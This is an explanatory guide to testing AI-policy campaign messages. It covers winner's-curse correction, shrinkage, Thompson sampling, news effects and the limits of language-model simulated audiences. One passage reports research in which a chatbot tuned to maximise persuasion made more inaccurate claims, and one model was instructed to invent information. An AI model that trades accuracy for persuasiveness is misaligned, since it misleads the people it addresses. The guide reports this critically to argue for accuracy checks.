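A message that comes first in a test usually looks better than it is. Suppose a group tests twenty messages, each of which truly adds 3 points to support for a policy. The standard error of each estimate is 2 points, so chance will push some estimates well above 3 and others well below. If the errors are independent, the highest of twenty will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors too high:

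apparent effect of the best message = 3 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ 6.7 points

The group would announce a message more than twice as effective as the others, although all twenty are equally good. Statistical significance offers no protection, because 6.7 is more than three standard errors above zero. The message does work, but its apparent lead over the others is luck. (If all the messages share one control group, their errors partly move together. With a control group the same size as each message group, the best would appear to add about 5.6 points.)

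The simplest correction is to test the winner again on new people. Its good luck in the first sample doesn't affect the second, so the new estimate will be 3 points on average. The group should report that estimate rather than average it with the first, which was inflated by luck. The retest also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If the standard error is 2 again, the second estimate could easily fall anywhere between −1 and 7.

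A group that can't afford a retest can use shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of all the messages:

corrected effect = average + *w* × (estimate − average)

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *e* is the standard error and *s* is the spread of the true effects. To estimate *s*², the group subtracts *e*² from the variance of its twenty estimates. In this example, the estimates should have a variance of about 4, all of it due to chance. So *s* and *w* are both about zero, and the winner's corrected effect is 3.

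If the messages really differ, shrinkage preserves part of the winner's lead. Suppose the average is still 3 points, but the true effects have a spread of 1.5, half the average, as in the campaign experiments. The best of the twenty will appear to add about 7.7 points, which is 4.7 above the average. The weight is 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36, so the corrected effect is 3 + 0.36 × 4.7, or about 4.7 points. Choosing the winner would then gain 1.7 points over choosing at random, which is worthwhile but much less than the apparent gain of 4.7.

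### Sending more people to the better message

In an ordinary randomised test, half the people may see a message that is clearly losing. Adaptive allocation avoids some of this by changing the shares as answers come in. The most common method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), technology companies rediscovered it in the 2000s and now use it widely. For an outcome such as signing a petition, it works like this:

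1. Show each message to the same number of people at first. *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education* (2023) calls this the burn-in period.
2. Count how many people signed (*S*) and how many did not (*F*) for each message. A beta distribution with parameters *S* + 1 and *F* + 1 then describes which signing rates are plausible for that message. It is wide when few people have seen the message and narrows as more do.
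3. Draw one random rate from each message's distribution, and show the next person the message with the highest draw.
4. Record whether that person signs, update the counts and repeat from step 3.

Over many people, the share who see each message approaches the probability that it is the best. Suppose that 12 of the first 100 people who see message A sign, and 8 of the first 100 who see B. The probability that A is better is about 82%, so about 164 of the next 200 people see A and 36 see B. If 15 of those 164 and 4 of those 36 sign, B has a slightly higher signing rate in the second wave (11% against 9%). The probability that A is better, and therefore its share of the next wave, falls to about 64%.

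A group can make the shift smaller by raising each probability to a power below 1 before dividing the audience. With a power of one half, A's share of the second wave would be 68% instead of 82%. A power of zero splits the audience equally.

Thompson sampling suits the release stage, when the people who see the message are the ones the campaign wants to reach and each response arrives within minutes. Equal groups are usually better for the comparison and the retest, which aim to measure how well a message works. *Algorithms for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (2021) explains one reason. A message that does badly at first by chance is shown to fewer people, so its low estimate may never recover, whereas one that does well by chance is shown to more people, whose responses correct the estimate. Adaptive allocation would also assign too few people to a control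 group, since people who read nothing about AI will probably sign least often.

Thompson sampling also assumes that signing rates stay the same during the test, a risky assumption when AI is in the news. In the invented example below, A and B are equally good, but alarming news doubles the signing rate in the second week.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 55 of 500 sign (11%) | 45 of 500 sign (9%) |
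| Second week | 170 of 850 sign (20%) | 30 of 150 sign (20%) |
| Total | 225 of 1,350 (17%) | 75 of 650 (12%) |

Message A had a small lead by chance in the first week, so 85% of people were shown it in the second week, when everyone was more willing to sign. The resulting 5-point gap in the totals has nothing to do with the messages. Comparing messages A and B within each week would remove most of the problem, and keeping the groups equal in size would have prevented it.

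*Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) describes a variant of Thompson sampling by Kasy and Sautmann for groups that want to choose a winner at the end and don't mind how many people sign during the test. It makes each message's share of the sample proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the message is the best. If three messages have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, Thompson sampling gives them those shares. The variant gives them about 47%, 42% and 11%, splitting the sample more evenly between the two leaders to help tell them apart.

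### Winners that are less true

A cycle of testing and revision improves whatever the group measures. If the group measures clicks or worry, each round will favour versions that are more alarming or leave out an awkward qualification, and each change may be too small for anyone to object to.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested something close to an automated version of this cycle and found that accuracy fell. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's belief. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. On open models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, this made the chatbot 2.3 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method,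 about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods do not seem to be why people were persuaded. When one model was told to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A campaign can therefore insist on accuracy without assuming that this will make its messages less persuasive.

To stop the drift, a group needs checks that can veto a winner. Someone who knows the subject, and preferably did not write the message, should check every claim each time the text changes. The comparison should also include a comprehension question, such as whether deleting a line of code would stop a model from lying. Here are some invented results:

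| | Rise in concern | Correct answer | Accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | – | 30% | – |
| Message A | 4 points | 48% | Passed |
| Message B | 7 points | 31% | Passed |
| Message C | 8 points | 45% | One false claim |

C raised concern the most, but it fails the accuracy check. If the group corrects the false claim, it has to test C again, because the claim may have produced part of the effect. B frightened people without teaching them anything, so a group that wants concern "for valid reasons" should choose A. The group has to set these rules in the first stage, because an 8-point gain makes it tempting to excuse a small exaggeration.

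Safe to Say, a project that writes free talking points on AI policy, unintentionally provides an example. *The other side tested their message. Here’s what that costs you* takes a paragraph about political spending through five stages of revision. An early revision explains that the $175 million in spending came from two political committees, one backed by OpenAI and one funded by Anthropic. Safe to Say's home page describes the two as competing. The final version drops that explanation and says "the AI industry" spent the money to elect friendly legislators instead of meeting safety standards. It also says that every industry in America meets safety standards, which is untrue as written. Safe to Say tells readers that the core facts never changed.

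The same revision replaces "ban" with "standards", because research on climate messages found that "ban" lowered support by 9 to 20 points. But ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence, so if it made that substitution, it would be winning support for a different policy.

### When events overtake the result

A result can also go out of date before the group uses it. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested messages early in the Covid pandemic and found one that did better than a standard public health message. A repeat of the study about two weeks later, under nearly identical conditions, found no significant advantage. The paper suggests that the first result was a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime. The first explanation is the winner's error again, and a single retest can't show which explanation is right.

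News can also improve a message, as it did when the Hugging Face break-in gave Engagious a real incident to describe in its August script. A group that had tested and rejected an extinction message in June 2026 would have had good reason to test it again that autumn.

Test results can stay useful for months. When Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, the advertisements that did better the first time also tended to do better the second. General rules about tone and speaker, however, did not carry over from one election to the next. A group can probably keep using a winning text for some months, but should be more cautious about concluding that every future text should imitate it.

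The safest way to account for news events is to include the previous winning message and a control group in every comparison. If people in the control group have become more worried, events have changed the audience. If the previous winner's advantage over the control group has shrunk, the message has become less effective, perhaps because everyone has now heard its content. The group running the tests could also agree in advance which events call for an early retest, such as a serious AI accident or a new bill.

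### Simulated audiences

Recruiting people is the slowest and most expensive part of the cycle, so some testers ask a language model to play the audience. Safe to Say does this with 17 simulated characters, including congressional staffers, journalists and members of the public. According to *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, each character first decides whether it would ignore a message. The project also simulates retelling, in which a staffer describes the message to a colleague, who tells a partner, who tells a friend. In its example, the $175 million figure drops out, and the friend hears only that some people want to stop technology companies from donating to campaigns.

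Safe to Say calls its simulation a screening tool, not a prediction engine, and the person who runs it overrides the results when a high-scoring message seems likely to backfire. That is a sensible use. But the project also claims that its revised message "changes minds" without reporting any test of that message on people.

The best case for simulation comes from Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would under each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier version of the study reported a correlation of 0.85. The model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and it did well even on studies that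 were unpublished when its training data ended.

Predicting which of a campaign's messages will work best is harder than that correlation suggests. The 469 effects came from experiments on many subjects, and it is easier to tell large effects from negligible ones across such different treatments than to rank twenty paragraphs about AI risk. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, most of which compared many treatments for the same problem. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that correlations were also low for experiments outside surveys and for differences between demographic groups. According to *The AI interviewer*, when Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments, the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, so it is a poor guide to which message suits which audience.

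Simulated effect sizes are also unreliable and can be too large or too small. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that GPT-4's predictions in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues were about twice as large as the real effects. By contrast, Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that a smaller model recovered only 39% of the real effect in thousands of tests of news headlines. A campaign therefore can't correct a simulation's predictions by simply halving or doubling them. Spotify's researchers could correct the predictions using past human results, but only some statistical methods worked, and nobody can verify that such a correction holds for a new kind of message.

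Language models can also give realistic answers while misestimating the effects of messages. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to simulate 59,508 real participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The language models matched people's individual answers almost as well as ordinary statistical models fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the effects of messages were twice as large as the statistical models' errors. These errors were about 9 points on a 100-point scale, three times the 3-point effect a campaign might hope to measure. Giving the language models examples of similar people's answers made the individual answers more realistic but made most of the estimated effects less accurate.

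The errors were largest for action. Belief and action were almost unrelated among the human participants, with a correlation of 0.11, but the correlation was 0.39 in one model's simulated answers. Simulated people who are convinced will too often take action, which hides the gap between concern and mobilisation that campaigners most need to measure. Li and Ji used small models that are now dated. Newer ones may do better, but a campaign would have to check this on its own messages.

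For now, a simulation is most useful before the human screening stage, for cutting a hundred drafts to twenty. A group can test whether this helps by having the simulation choose fifteen of the twenty and picking the other five at random from its rejects. If the rejects do just as well with people over several cycles, the simulation isn't improving the selection. The group could also check the retelling exercise with people, by asking one person to summarise a message from memory for a second, who then summarises it for a third, and comparing what the third person receives with what the simulation predicted.
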